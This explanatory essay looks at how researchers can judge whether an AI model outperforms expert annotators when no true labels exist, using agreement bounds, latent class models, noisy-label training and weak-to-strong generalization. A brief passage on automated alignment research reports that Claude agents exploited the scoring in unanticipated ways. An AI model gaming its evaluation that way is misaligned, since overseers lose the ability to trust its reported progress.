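1. Two readers agree whenever both are right, and sometimes when both are wrong. Their agreement is therefore at least the share of cases on which both are right.
2. Xu and colleagues assume that readers are positively correlated, meaning that a reader is at least as likely to be right when another reader is right. If the two are right in shares a and b of all cases, both are then right in at least a × b of them.
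3. In a group of K readers, pair every reader with every reader, including themselves. The average of a × b over all K² pairs is the square of the group's average accuracy.
4. The square of the average accuracy is therefore no larger than the average agreement, so:

average true accuracy ≤ √(average agreement over all K² pairs)

Readers always agree with themselves, which raises the cap, especially in small groups. Xu and colleagues also give an approximate formula that excludes these self-comparisons. Its cap is lower, but is guaranteed to hold only if the readers are equally accurate.

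The exact cap holds even without positive correlation, though that assumption is reasonable because easy cases tend to be easy for everyone. On any case, the share of readers who are right can't exceed the share who gave the most popular answer. Averaging the most popular answer's share over all cases gives a second cap, which is never higher than the exact one and assumes nothing about the readers. For yes/no labels, this second cap is equivalent to a bound that Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2016), in *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, attribute to Smyth: whatever the truth is, at least the minority must be wrong.

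### A floor under the model's accuracy

The model can match the majority because both are right or because both give the same wrong answer. Assume that when the majority is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right answer as to repeat the majority's wrong one. Then:

agreement = (both right) + (same wrong answer) ≤ (both right) + (only the model right) = the model's true accuracy

On a yes/no question, this means the model must be right on at least half of the cases the majority gets wrong. If it repeats more than half of the majority's mistakes, its agreement with the majority is higher than its true accuracy, so agreement is no longer a floor for accuracy.

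This assumption may not hold for a model trained on labels from similar readers, because the model may have learned to make the same mistakes as the majority. Xu and colleagues call the assumption mild because even random guessing satisfies it, but a random guesser's mistakes are independent of the majority's.

Their wording is also slightly too weak for questions with three or more possible answers. It requires only that the model give the right answer more often than any other single answer. Suppose that when the majority is wrong, the model is right 40% of the time and gives each of two wrong answers 30% of the time. This meets the requirement, but if the model's wrong answers always match the majority's, it repeats 60% of the majority's mistakes and the floor fails.

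### Colours, shapes and sentences

Xu and colleagues first tried the method on images whose correct answers they knew. Each image contained 20 to 40 coloured shapes. Ten people recruited online named the most common colour in 100 images and the most common shape in another 100. The models were object detectors trained on either 512 or 128 computer-generated images.

The people were right 84% of the time about colour and 54% about shape. These rates rose to 85% and 59% on images that another person had got right, so their errors were positively correlated. When most people chose the wrong colour, both models were always right. When most chose the wrong shape, the stronger model was right 89% of the time and the weaker one 58%.

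Every floor was below the model's true accuracy, and every cap was above the people's average. The stronger model's floor was above both caps with more than four annotators for colour and more than six for shape. The weaker model was only slightly better than people at colour, and the test couldn't clearly separate the two.

These results support the algebra more than the assumption behind the floor. The models were trained on generated images, so nothing in their training would have taught them the annotators' mistakes. Even so, the weaker model's 58% was not far above the 50% that guarantees the floor, and that figure seems to come from only 19 images.

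Xu and colleagues then applied the method to the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), where the correct answers are unknown. Five people judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. For the 10,000 test items, the human cap was 0.904. The approximate formula gave 0.879, which implies that two people agreed about 77% of the time. The best model, SemBERT, scored 0.919 against the majority judgment, which exceeded both caps. An earlier model scored 0.899, which exceeded only the approximate cap.

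The paper reports 99.99% confidence that SemBERT beats the average annotator, but that figure uses the approximate cap. With the exact cap, the same calculation gives only about 70%. The drop matters less than it seems to, because the calculation uses a very cautious inequality, and a lead of 1.5 points on 10,000 items is several standard errors.

The floor's assumption is a bigger worry because SemBERT was trained on labels from the same corpus and could have learned the annotators' habits. Without correct answers, nobody can check how often it repeated their mistakes.

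### A medical example

Suppose radiologists decide whether scans show a tumour. Any two of them agree on 70% of scans, and a model matches the majority opinion on 88%.

With three radiologists, three of the nine pairs match a radiologist with themselves, so they have 100% agreement, and the other six have 70%. The average is 80%, and the cap is its square root, 89.4%. The model's floor of 88% is below that cap, so the test is inconclusive. With ten radiologists, the average agreement is 73% and the cap is 85.4%, so the model passes. Different radiologists still agree 70% of the time, but the cap is lower because self-pairs are now a tenth of all pairs instead of a third.

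The cap based on the most popular answer is lower here. For three radiologists to agree pairwise on 70% of scans, they must be unanimous on 55% and split two to one on 45%. At most two of the three can be right about a split scan, so their average accuracy can't exceed 85% (0.55 + 0.45 × 2/3). The model passes against this cap with only three radiologists, if the floor holds. With ten radiologists, the cap would be 83.6% or lower.

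The number of scans matters too. With ten radiologists and the exact cap, the paper's inequality would require each radiologist to read about 7,000 scans for 95% confidence. Ordinary standard errors suggest that several hundred would be enough.

### Beating the average reader is not beating the panel

The certificate concerns the average reader. It can't show whether the model is better than the readers' joint label, as the same example demonstrates. If everyone's errors were independent, agreement and accuracy would be linked by the formulas used earlier for panels, and each person's accuracy would follow from the two observed figures:

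| | Three radiologists | Ten radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between any two | 70% | 70% |
| Model's agreement with the majority | 88% | 88% |
| Each radiologist's true accuracy | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| Majority's true accuracy | 91.1% | 98.6% |
| **Model's true accuracy** | **96.2%** | **89.1%** |

With three radiologists, the model fails the test with the exact cap despite being more accurate than the panel, but with ten it passes even though its accuracy is more than nine points below the panel's.

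Researchers could try to extend the result with a second, independent panel by treating each panel's joint label as the answer of a single reader. Two panels of three such radiologists would agree on about 84% of scans. Exactly one panel is right when they disagree, and at best both are right when they agree, so their average accuracy can't exceed 91.9%. The lower bound on the model's accuracy has to be higher than that to show that the model outperforms the panels on average.

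A flawless model wouldn't pass if it were compared with only one of the panels, because it would match that panel only when the panel was right, which is 91.1% of the time. The researchers would have to pool the votes of all six radiologists. If a coin toss settled ties, the pooled label would be right 95.4% of the time, so a flawless model would match it that often and pass. Any model with a true accuracy above about 96% would also pass if errors were independent.

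Two panels can therefore extend the method in principle, but they would show only that the model was better than a typical panel of three. The certificate doesn't cover all six radiologists together, who are more accurate than either panel. Testing the model against all six would require a larger group.

The panels also need to make their errors independently, which having different members does not guarantee. Suppose both panels misread the same 10% of scans because of how their members trained, and otherwise behave as before. They would then agree more often, and the cap would rise to 92.7%. A flawless model would match the pooled label on only 86% of scans, which is below the cap, so it would fail.

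### When the model has learned the panel's mistakes

If the readers share habits, a good model can fail the test, and a bad model with the same habits can pass it.

In an invented example, ten radiologists are each right on 90% of ordinary scans, which make up 60% of the total. On the other 40%, something misleading in the image leaves each of them right only 30% of the time. Their average accuracy is 66%. Any two agree on 72.4% of scans, so the exact cap is 86.7%. The majority gets most of the misleading scans wrong and is right about 64% of the time overall. A model that copies the majority perfectly has a floor of 100% and passes easily, even though its accuracy is also about 64%, slightly below the average radiologist's.

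The cap is correct in this example, but the floor is wrong because the model is never right when the majority is wrong. This can happen even if the model isn't a perfect copy. In the earlier example of two models changing places, Model B matched its panel on 94% of films but was right about only 88%.

Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of correct answers to check their assumptions. This is good advice, but it brings back the outside truth that the method was meant to avoid needing. The set also can't be very small, because only cases the majority gets wrong can test the floor. If the majority is wrong on 10% of cases, 200 verified cases would include about 20 such errors, and the estimated share of repeated mistakes would be uncertain by as much as 22 percentage points either way.

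A 2026 review of dental AI, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, runs into the same difficulty. Apical periodontitis is inflammation around the tip of a tooth's root, and human readers of ordinary dental X-rays miss some of it. The review calculates what a model's reported score would imply about real disease if the model treated the diseased teeth that the reader missed like any others that the reader called healthy:

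true sensitivity = (model's sensitivity against the reader × reader's true sensitivity) + (model's false positive rate against the reader × share of diseased teeth the reader missed)

For example, if the reader finds 60% of diseased teeth and the model has 90% sensitivity and specificity against the reader, the model finds 58% of diseased teeth (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). The review presents this as a scenario, not a correction. A model that finds more of the diseased teeth the reader missed would do better, and one that misses the same ones as the reader would do worse. Scores against the reader's labels can't distinguish between these models.

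### Estimating the truth and everyone's accuracy together

The true accuracies in the table of three and ten radiologists came from assuming that errors were independent. Latent class models use the same assumption to estimate much more. They treat each patient's condition as a hidden, or "latent", variable and work out which combination of prevalence and error rates would best explain the pattern of answers. Dawid and Skene published an influential version in 1979. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes it, the procedure alternates between two steps:

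1. Use the current estimates of prevalence and each reader's error rates to calculate the probability that each patient has the disease.
2. Use those probabilities in place of the truth to estimate the prevalence and error rates again.

The researcher starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and repeats the steps until the figures stop changing.

Unlike a majority vote, a latent class model can favor the minority answer. Suppose that 20% of patients have a disease. An AI with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% calls a patient positive, while two clinicians, each with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%, call the patient negative. The probability of being sick and getting these answers is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0288, and the probability of being healthy and getting them is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0196. The patient is therefore about 60% likely to have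 the disease, even though both clinicians disagree with the AI. In principle, a latent class model could therefore show that an AI is better than a panel.

The number of readers determines whether there is enough information. Three readers can produce eight patterns of yes/no answers, which give seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns: the prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities. Two readers give only three independent frequencies for five unknowns.

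In 1980 Hui and Walter proposed getting around this for two tests by using two populations with different prevalences, which gives six frequencies and six unknowns. *Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) notes that the approach assumes each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both populations and that the tests err independently. Equal sensitivity is doubtful if one population comes from a hospital and the other from a screening programme, since advanced disease is usually easier to see.

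### What happens when errors are not independent

A latent class model that assumes two tests err independently attributes any agreement beyond chance to both tests detecting the disease. When the tests make the same mistakes, the model therefore counts that agreement as evidence that they are accurate.

Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived formulas that show this directly, then tried the method on three hearing tests given to 666 subjects. They also knew who was truly impaired, so they could compare the estimates with the truth:

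| | Estimated sensitivity | True sensitivity | Estimated specificity | True specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Test 1** | 84.1% | 66.4% | 87.1% | 59.9% |
| **Test 2** | 76.2% | 62.5% | 86.7% | 64.0% |
| **Test 3** | 89.8% | 75.1% | 68.8% | 46.3% |

The model overestimated every figure by 13 to 27 points. It estimated the prevalence at 54%, but the true prevalence was 42%. For the 207 subjects who tested positive on all three tests, it estimated a 99% chance of hearing impairment, but only 63% were impaired. The true answers confirmed that the tests' errors were positively correlated.

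Pepe and Janes could not have discovered this without the true answers. With three tests, estimating the seven unknowns uses all seven frequencies, so none are left to check independence. They cautioned strongly against using the method with only three tests. In the published version, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), they wrote that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

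With more tests, there are more observed frequencies than quantities to estimate in the basic model, so statisticians can add correlated errors, but they have to decide which errors are correlated and how. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) found that choosing the wrong structure can bias the estimates, and that with few tests the data may not be enough to identify the right one. Two models can fit about equally well but give different accuracy estimates. *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research* (van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues) also found problems with using goodness-of-fit tests to detect dependent errors.

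### How a block of clinicians can become the "truth"

Suppose three clinicians trained at the same hospital and learned a method of reading scans that is wrong for 15% of patients. Each clinician departs from the method at random 2% of the time. An AI is right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent of the clinicians' errors. For simplicity, suppose also that half of the patients are sick and that errors are equally common among the sick and the healthy.

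| | True accuracy | Accuracy estimated by a latent class model |
|---|---|---|
| **Each clinician** | 83.6% | 98% |
| **AI** | 95% | 81.5% |

The model treats the hospital's way of reading as if it were the disease. It therefore estimates that the clinicians, who nearly always follow that way of reading, are nearly perfect, and it counts most of the AI's correct disagreements as errors. Collecting data from more patients wouldn't help. No goodness-of-fit test could reject the model either, because errors measured against the hospital's reading are independent, as the model assumes, and so it fits the data perfectly.

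The same thing can happen in the AI's favour. If three programs trained on the same data replaced the three clinicians, and a clinician with independent errors replaced the AI, the statistical model would estimate that the programs were nearly perfect and the clinician was much worse. The errors of leading language models are strongly correlated, so a researcher could produce a "superhuman" result this way by accident.

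### Recent uses in medicine

Some recent medical studies try to allow for shared errors. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* (2025) used a latent class model to assess four algorithms that search patients' records for pneumonia. The researchers first assumed that the algorithms erred independently. They then fitted a second version in which the algorithm based on diagnostic codes could share errors with two others, one based on the recorded reason for treatment and one on radiology. Comparing such versions shows how much the results depend on assuming independence, but the researchers still had to choose which pairs of algorithms could share errors.

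The breast-cancer slides Olayinka re-analyzed come from the NuCLS collection, whose makers inferred labels from several pathologists' readings with a procedure like Dawid and Skene's. Olayinka cautions that such labels are a statistical construct, not verified biological truth, and therefore estimated only how often the separate program would agree with a new reader. The observed rate was about 55%, but the estimates ranged from about 41% to 65%, depending on assumptions about such things as missing readings and how closely the program's answers tracked the readers'.

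Inferred labels can also change which program ranks first. Lampert and colleagues compared several ways of merging annotators' outlines in four kinds of image, including medical images of blood vessels, and found that the programs' ranking depended heavily on the method used. One method was STAPLE, which is widely used in medical imaging and estimates the true outline and each annotator's accuracy together. Its results were close to the average of the scores against each annotator separately, but they tended to get worse when there were few annotators or when the annotators differed greatly.

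Pepe and Janes concluded that researchers must justify their assumptions about shared errors partly from a clear clinical definition of the disease and from biological knowledge of how the tests produce their results. A blood test and a scan can fail for different reasons, which gives some support for treating their errors as independent. That argument is much harder to make for a panel and an AI that look at the same image, particularly if the AI learned from radiologists' labels.

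## Can a model trained on experts' labels become more accurate than those experts?

A model trained on experts' labels can sometimes become more accurate than those experts. The scoring ceiling comes from the labels used to test the model and doesn't limit what it can learn from its training labels. The two sets of labels are easy to confuse because both often come from the same kind of panel. Whether the model becomes more accurate than the experts depends mainly on whether their mistakes are random or follow a pattern that it can detect in the images.

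### Random errors and systematic errors

Suppose a large set of training X-rays includes 1,000 from patients with pneumonia. Radiologists recognize the pneumonia in 800, miss it in 200, and label every healthy patient correctly.

If the radiologists missed the 200 at random, for instance because they were tired, those films look just like the other 800. A model that receives only the images can't separate the mislabeled films from the rest, so its most accurate prediction for any such film is the more common label, pneumonia. Trained on enough films, it would therefore detect nearly every new case, even though the radiologists caught only 80%.

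Now suppose all 200 misses occur because the radiologists always overlook pneumonia behind the heart. These films do look different from the rest, so the model can learn to treat patches behind the heart as healthy. It will then miss the same kind of patient as the radiologists, and training it on more films labelled this way will only make it miss them more consistently.

If the same radiologists also label the test films, the better model gets the lower score:

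| Radiologists' mistakes | Model's true sensitivity | Model's agreement with the labels on patients with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 100% | 80% |
| Systematic | 80% | 100% |

Real labels contain both kinds of error. If 100 of the misses were random and 100 were behind the heart, the model could reach a sensitivity of 90%. Errors habitual to only one radiologist in ten, unlike those all ten share, also tend to average out as long as the films are assigned at random, because the other nine label similar films correctly.

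Random errors can also make a model less accurate if they are frequent enough. If the radiologists missed 60% of pneumonias at random, the model would classify every film showing pneumonia as "healthy", because that would be the more likely label. It would still score these films as more suspicious than films of healthy people, so lowering the threshold for a positive result would solve the problem. But to choose the right threshold, the developers would need to know how often the radiologists miss pneumonia.

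### Formulas that copied psychologists

Psychologists studied this question long before neural networks could read X-rays. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) analyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients, whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as either psychotic or neurotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire, and rated how likely the patient was to be psychotic. Goldberg then fitted a weighted sum of 11 MMPI scores to each psychologist's ratings. He used the diagnoses only to test these formulas.

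The table shows how closely the ratings and formulas correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

| | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Typical formula copied from one psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Formula copied from that average | 0.33 |
| Best psychologist | 0.39 |
| Best formula copied from one psychologist | 0.43 |
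| Formula fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the psychologist they were modeled on. When Goldberg built the formulas from only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons. He attributed this to human inconsistency. A bored or tired psychologist may rate the same profile differently on different days, while a formula always gives it the same rating.

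The typical formula was no more accurate than the psychologists as a group, because averaging their 29 ratings had already removed most of the inconsistency. A few formulas were more accurate than the group, but Goldberg found no reliable way to identify them without knowing the diagnoses. He also quoted an earlier warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a formula will repeat any misconception the judges share.

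The advantage was small, and the diagnoses were an imperfect standard. Goldberg marked only three of the seven patient groups as "uncontaminated", which presumably means the questionnaire had not influenced their diagnoses. The typical formula was more accurate than the typical psychologist in the two smaller of these groups (77 and 42 patients) but less accurate in the largest (0.13 against 0.20, with 181 patients).

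### Networks that learned from unreliable labels

*Who Said What* (Guan, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) gives a more striking example, using pictures of handwritten digits. A small network trained on correct labels misread 1.0% of the test images. When the researchers replaced half of the training labels with random wrong digits, the error rate rose to only 2.3%. With 80% of the labels wrong, it was 8.2%.

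The network could learn from such bad labels because the mistakes were spread evenly over nine wrong answers. A picture of a 3 had the right label 20% of the time and each wrong label only about 9% of the time, so "3" was still its most common label. But the network needed far more data, since 60,000 of these labels were only about as useful as 1,000 correct ones. Guan and colleagues write that a network can outperform its teacher "provided the teacher's errors are random".

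They then studied photographs of the eye that ophthalmologists had graded for diabetic retinopathy on a five-step scale. Two doctors grading the same photograph agreed 55.4% of the time, and a doctor grading a photograph twice gave it the same grade 70.7% of the time. Some of the disagreement therefore came from individual doctors grading inconsistently, which a network can average out, but the doctors also seem to have had different grading habits.

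Guan and colleagues trained a network to predict the grade that each doctor would give a photograph, treating the doctors who had graded the fewest photographs as a single doctor. Averaging these predictions gave an error rate of 21.9%, compared with 23.8% for the usual approach of training a network on each photograph's average grade. Giving some doctors more weight than others reduced the error rate to 20.6%.

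Three retina specialists graded 3,547 photographs, and their adjudicated grades served as the test labels. The researchers excluded these specialists' grades from the training data. The new method clearly brought the network's grades closer to the specialists', but the paper gives no scores for the ophthalmologists on the same photographs. It therefore shows a network outperforming its teachers on digits but doesn't establish this for eye photographs.

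### Can a network overcome biased readers?

Hibi, Zhu and Tyrrell (2023), in *Can Machine Learning Be Better than Biased Readers?*, added errors to the labels of 1,000 chest X-rays of children, half of whom had pneumonia. In some versions, the simulated readers mislabeled 5% to 25% of the X-rays at random. In others, all their mistakes were false alarms or all were misses. The researchers trained an ordinary network on these labels, and another with a penalty for giving different answers to two flipped copies of the same X-ray. The penalty makes a network less likely to memorize individual wrong labels.

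On 624 test films with their original labels, the ordinary network had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.79, and the one with the penalty had 0.75 to 0.84. Hibi and colleagues concluded that a network can overcome individual readers' biases, provided the readers don't all share the same bias. They called correcting a shared bias "near impossible".

The evidence supports a weaker conclusion. A simulated reader who mislabels 5% of films has an AUC of 0.95, and one who mislabels 25% has an AUC of 0.75. The better network's highest AUC was 0.84, so it could have outperformed only the readers with the highest error rates.

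The "systematic" errors were also easier to overcome than real ones. The mistakes all went in one direction, but the researchers chose which films to mislabel at random, so nothing in a film showed that its label was wrong. Radiologists who overlook pneumonia behind the heart make mistakes that a network can learn. Hibi and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated biases did not depend on the images.

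### Weak-to-strong generalization

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI asked whether a capable language model could learn from a less capable one and surpass it. They were interested in how people might supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model in place of the people. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe the procedure:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then use it to label new examples. This is the weak supervisor.
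2. Train a much larger model, the student, on the weak supervisor's labels.
3. Train another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done.

They measured success by the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student's accuracy − weak supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − weak supervisor's accuracy)

For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 70%, and the model trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half of the 20-point gap. A student that only copies its supervisor recovers none of it.

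The students nearly always did better than their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Gain from the best extra method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80%, with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were closer in size | Higher when models of intermediate size passed the labels on in stages |
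| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | 10 to 20 percentage points |

On the language tasks, the best method rewarded the student for giving confident answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. This helped because the student had probably learned a good deal about the tasks from the text in its original training, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task to perform. A network that learns to read X-rays entirely from radiologists' labels has had no such earlier training.

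Burns and colleagues also tested how much the type of error matters, using two equally accurate sets of labels for a set of science questions. When the mistakes were random, the student did much better than its labels. When the mistakes came from a weak model that used only some of the information available to the student, the student could easily reproduce them and did little better than the weak model.

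In a more extreme test, Burns and colleagues added the weak model's answer to the text of every question. This made copying trivial, and the students recovered almost none of the gap (0.2%, compared with about 20% on the original tasks). They worry that future models may be very good at predicting human mistakes, because they learn from so much human writing. If so, these experiments may exaggerate how far such models would surpass human teachers.

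### Later work on weak supervision

Later papers examine the limits of the method. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that the weak supervisor must be reasonably accurate and have well-calibrated confidence, and warns that too much training makes the student fit its supervisor's errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that combining the student's earlier training with the weak labels generally won't give the right answer if both are biased, however much data there is. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students trained on weak labels still tend to fall short of those trained on correct ones, and proposes learning which weak labels to trust.

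AI systems have since worked on the problem. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two people recovered 23% of the performance gap between two small language models in seven days. A team of Claude agents then raised this to 97% in five more days. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gain disappeared when Anthropic tried the result in production.

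The agents could check their progress against an evaluation server, which a developer without correct labels would lack. In its technical report on the project, Anthropic describes automated research as practical for problems with outcomes that can be graded. It also found that the agents exploited the scoring in ways it had not anticipated, and it now considers designing good evaluations the main bottleneck.

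### A test with medical images

*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) compared random and systematic errors on medical images. BiomedCLIP, a general-purpose medical AI model, labelled images in three public collections. The researchers also randomly flipped some of the collections' own labels to match BiomedCLIP's overall error rate. They then trained networks on each set of labels plus 10 to 1,000 correct labels. The table gives the networks' AUCs.

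| Images | Labels wrong | Trained with random errors | Trained with BiomedCLIP's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymph-node tissue, with or without cancer | 27% | 0.94–0.96 | 0.84–0.85 |
| Skin lesions, eight diagnoses | 21% | 0.78–0.81 | 0.59–0.74 |
| Chest X-rays, 15 labels | 28% | 0.58–0.60 | 0.62–0.63 |

The tissue results match the theory closely. BiomedCLIP's own AUC was 0.84, and networks trained on its labels did almost as well. Networks trained on labels that were just as inaccurate but had random mistakes did far better. Using a larger network barely helped. Adding BiomedCLIP's labels didn't help when there were already plenty of correct ones. A network trained on 5,000 correct labels had an AUC of 0.970, which fell to 0.874 when the researchers added 50,000 of BiomedCLIP's.

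The chest X-rays show that random errors aren't always the milder kind. Most of the findings were rare. If 50 films in 1,000 show a finding, flipping 28% of the labels leaves 36 true positives and 266 false ones. BiomedCLIP, by contrast, could somewhat distinguish abnormal films from normal ones, which is weak evidence for each finding. With enough films, the random errors should still average out, but the networks were trained on only 5,000.

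The labels in this test came from BiomedCLIP, an AI model larger than any of the networks trained on them, rather than from clinicians. For the skin lesions and X-rays, BiomedCLIP made only a crude choice between two categories. Clinicians' mistakes may be either more random or less random than BiomedCLIP's.

### Every demonstration needed better labels

In each of these experiments, the researchers tested their models on labels they trusted more than the training labels. Without those better labels, the improvements would have looked like errors. If Guan and colleagues had tested their digit network on labels as bad as its training labels, half of which were wrong, it would have scored about 49% instead of 97.7%. Goldberg's formulas had an average correlation of 0.77 with the psychologists' ratings, so without better labels they would have looked like imperfect copies of the psychologists.

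Better labels can also help during training. Burns and colleagues found that students often improved at first and then got worse as they began to copy their supervisors' mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking the student against correct answers. They call this "cheating" because people supervising a superhuman model would not have those answers.

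More unlabelled data can't always make up for a lack of correct labels. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove this for a simple class of students by constructing two situations with the same images, supervisors' labels and students, but different correct labels. In the first, the student's average squared error is 4.25 and its supervisor's is 3.25, so the student is less accurate. In the second, the errors are 8.25 and 11.25, so the student is more accurate. Without any correct labels, no method can reliably distinguish the two situations. Li and Cai show that correct labels can settle whether the student is more accurate, and that the number needed depends on how much the supervisors' labels leave unresolved and how small the student's lead is.

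## What kind of outside evidence can judge between AI and experts?

Correct labels can show that a model is better than the experts whose labels it was trained on, but for many diseases the experts' labels are the best available. In *When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?*, Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks (2008) argued that researchers can judge a claim to beat the current standard without a perfect reference if they compare the consequences of choosing one test over the other instead of estimating accuracy. For this they need a "fair umpire", a test or outcome that can distinguish diseased patients from healthy ones, though imperfectly, and that favours neither of the tests being compared.

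The argument has three principles:

1. Researchers should examine the cases in which the two tests disagree. Where the tests agree, choosing between them changes nothing.
2. The umpire can make mistakes, as long as they don't favour one test.
3. Many things can serve as the umpire, including what later happens to patients, how they respond to treatment, whether they were exposed to the cause of the disease, and the results of other tests.

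This resembles discrepant analysis, but researchers only check whether the umpire supports the AI or the experts, without revising labels or recalculating accuracy. According to the FDA's guidance, an umpire that isn't itself a reference standard is of little use, whereas Glasziou and colleagues accept a much weaker one if it is fair.

### Two tests for tuberculosis

People can carry tuberculosis for years without symptoms, and no test reliably identifies all of them. Doctors traditionally used a skin test, which can also be positive in people who have had the BCG vaccine. A newer blood test, ELISpot, detects immune cells that respond to proteins from the tuberculosis bacterium.

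In a tuberculosis outbreak at an English school, students' exposure to the infectious person provided outside evidence for comparing a blood test with the skin test. HospiMedica's *Rapid Blood Test More Accurate than Tuberculin Skin Test* reported that the two tests agreed on 89% of 535 students and disagreed on about 59. Exposure meant how near students had been to the infectious person and for how long, and the blood test's results tracked it more closely than the skin test's did. Exposure is an imperfect guide to infection because many exposed people don't catch the disease. But neither test could have influenced who was exposed, so the errors in this guide seem unlikely to favour the blood test.

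Glasziou and colleagues cite another study, which Deeks also worked on, that judged tests by which children later became ill. In *Prognostic Value of a T-Cell-Based Interferon-Gamma Biomarker in Child Tuberculosis Contacts*, Bakir, Millington and colleagues gave the blood test and the skin test to 908 children in Istanbul who lived with an infectious adult, then followed them for an average of 1.3 years. Fifteen developed tuberculosis. The blood test had flagged 381 children, including 11 of the 15, and the skin test had flagged 550, including 12 of the 15. The skin test therefore flagged 169 more children but only one more who developed tuberculosis.

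This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the tests had disagreed about only three of the 15 children who fell ill. Using later illness to judge the tests also introduced two possible biases, in opposite directions. Doctors gave 76% of the children a preventive drug, partly on the basis of the skin test, so some children whom it had correctly flagged may have stayed well and looked like false alarms. The doctor who diagnosed the new cases had also read the skin tests but didn't know the blood results, which could have favored the skin test.

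### An umpire that is right 75% of the time

Suppose an AI and a panel answer a yes/no question about 1,000 patients and disagree about 100 of them, so exactly one side is right in each dispute. An umpire that is right 75% of the time, whichever side is correct, agrees with the AI in 60 disputes.

The AI was probably right in more than 60. If it was right in x disputes, the umpire should support it in three-quarters of those and, by mistake, in a quarter of the rest:

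0.75x + 0.25(100 − x) = 60, so x = 70

The umpire's mistakes pull its verdicts towards an even split, which hides part of the AI's lead. The AI won 70 disputes and lost 30, so it made 40 fewer errors than the panel. The cases on which they agreed add the same number of errors to each side, so the AI's true accuracy over the 1,000 patients is four percentage points higher than the panel's. The calculation doesn't give either accuracy, and the two could be 97% and 93%, or 84% and 80%. But it does show that the AI is more accurate than the panel's joint label, which scoring the AI against that label can't show.

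A weak umpire requires more cases for a precise estimate. Allowing for chance, the estimate of 70 could be from about 51 to 89. A perfect umpire would have given an equally precise estimate from about 22 disputes. Researchers also need to know how often the umpire is right on disputed cases, which may be harder than ordinary ones. If it were right 90% of the time, 60 verdicts for the AI would mean about 63 real wins, and if it were right 65% of the time, about 83. The AI leads either way, so uncertainty about the umpire's accuracy affects the size of the lead more than its direction.

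Uneven mistakes are much more dangerous. Say the umpire still gets exactly 75 of the 100 disputes right and still supports the AI in 60:

| The umpire's 25 mistakes | Disputes the AI really won | Disputes the panel really won |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely whichever side was right | 70 | 30 |
| All in the AI's favour | 35 | 65 |
| All in the panel's favour | 85 | 15 |

A much smaller bias can also make the AI look better than the panel when it isn't. Suppose the AI and the panel were each right in 50 of 100 disputes. An umpire that was right 85% of the time when the AI was right, but only 65% of the time when the panel was right, would also support the AI in 60. Its overall accuracy would still be 75%. Collecting more cases wouldn't reveal the problem, because the share of verdicts for the AI would settle at 60%.

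An umpire can also be biased without knowing which answer came from the AI. If the AI diagnoses disease in more patients than the panel does, an umpire that overdiagnoses will tend to support the AI. To guard against this, researchers can compare how often the umpire finds disease in patients flagged only by the AI and in patients flagged only by the panel. A general tendency to overdiagnose should raise both rates.

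### How an umpire loses its neutrality

The usual candidates can each come to favour one side:

| Umpire | How it can favour one side |
|---|---|
| Biopsy | Doctors mostly biopsy patients whom the experts already suspect, and aim the needle where the experts saw something. |
| A stronger scan, such as CT for a disputed X-ray | The person who reads it may know what the experts or the AI concluded. |
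| Later events, such as a heart attack or death | Doctors treat the patients whom one side flagged, which can prevent the event. |
| The patient's own report | Patients may have heard the experts' diagnosis, which can change what they notice and report. |

Even when biopsies are accurate, a comparison can be biased if doctors biopsy the panel's suspected cases more often than the AI's. Suppose only the panel suspects cancer in 100 patients, only the AI suspects it in another 100, and 30 patients in each group have it. Doctors biopsy 90 of the panel's patients and ten of the AI's. If they choose these at random within each group, they will find about 27 cancers in the first group and three in the second. In a study that counts patients without a biopsy as healthy, the panel will appear to have found nine times as many of these cancers as the AI, although each correctly suspected 30.

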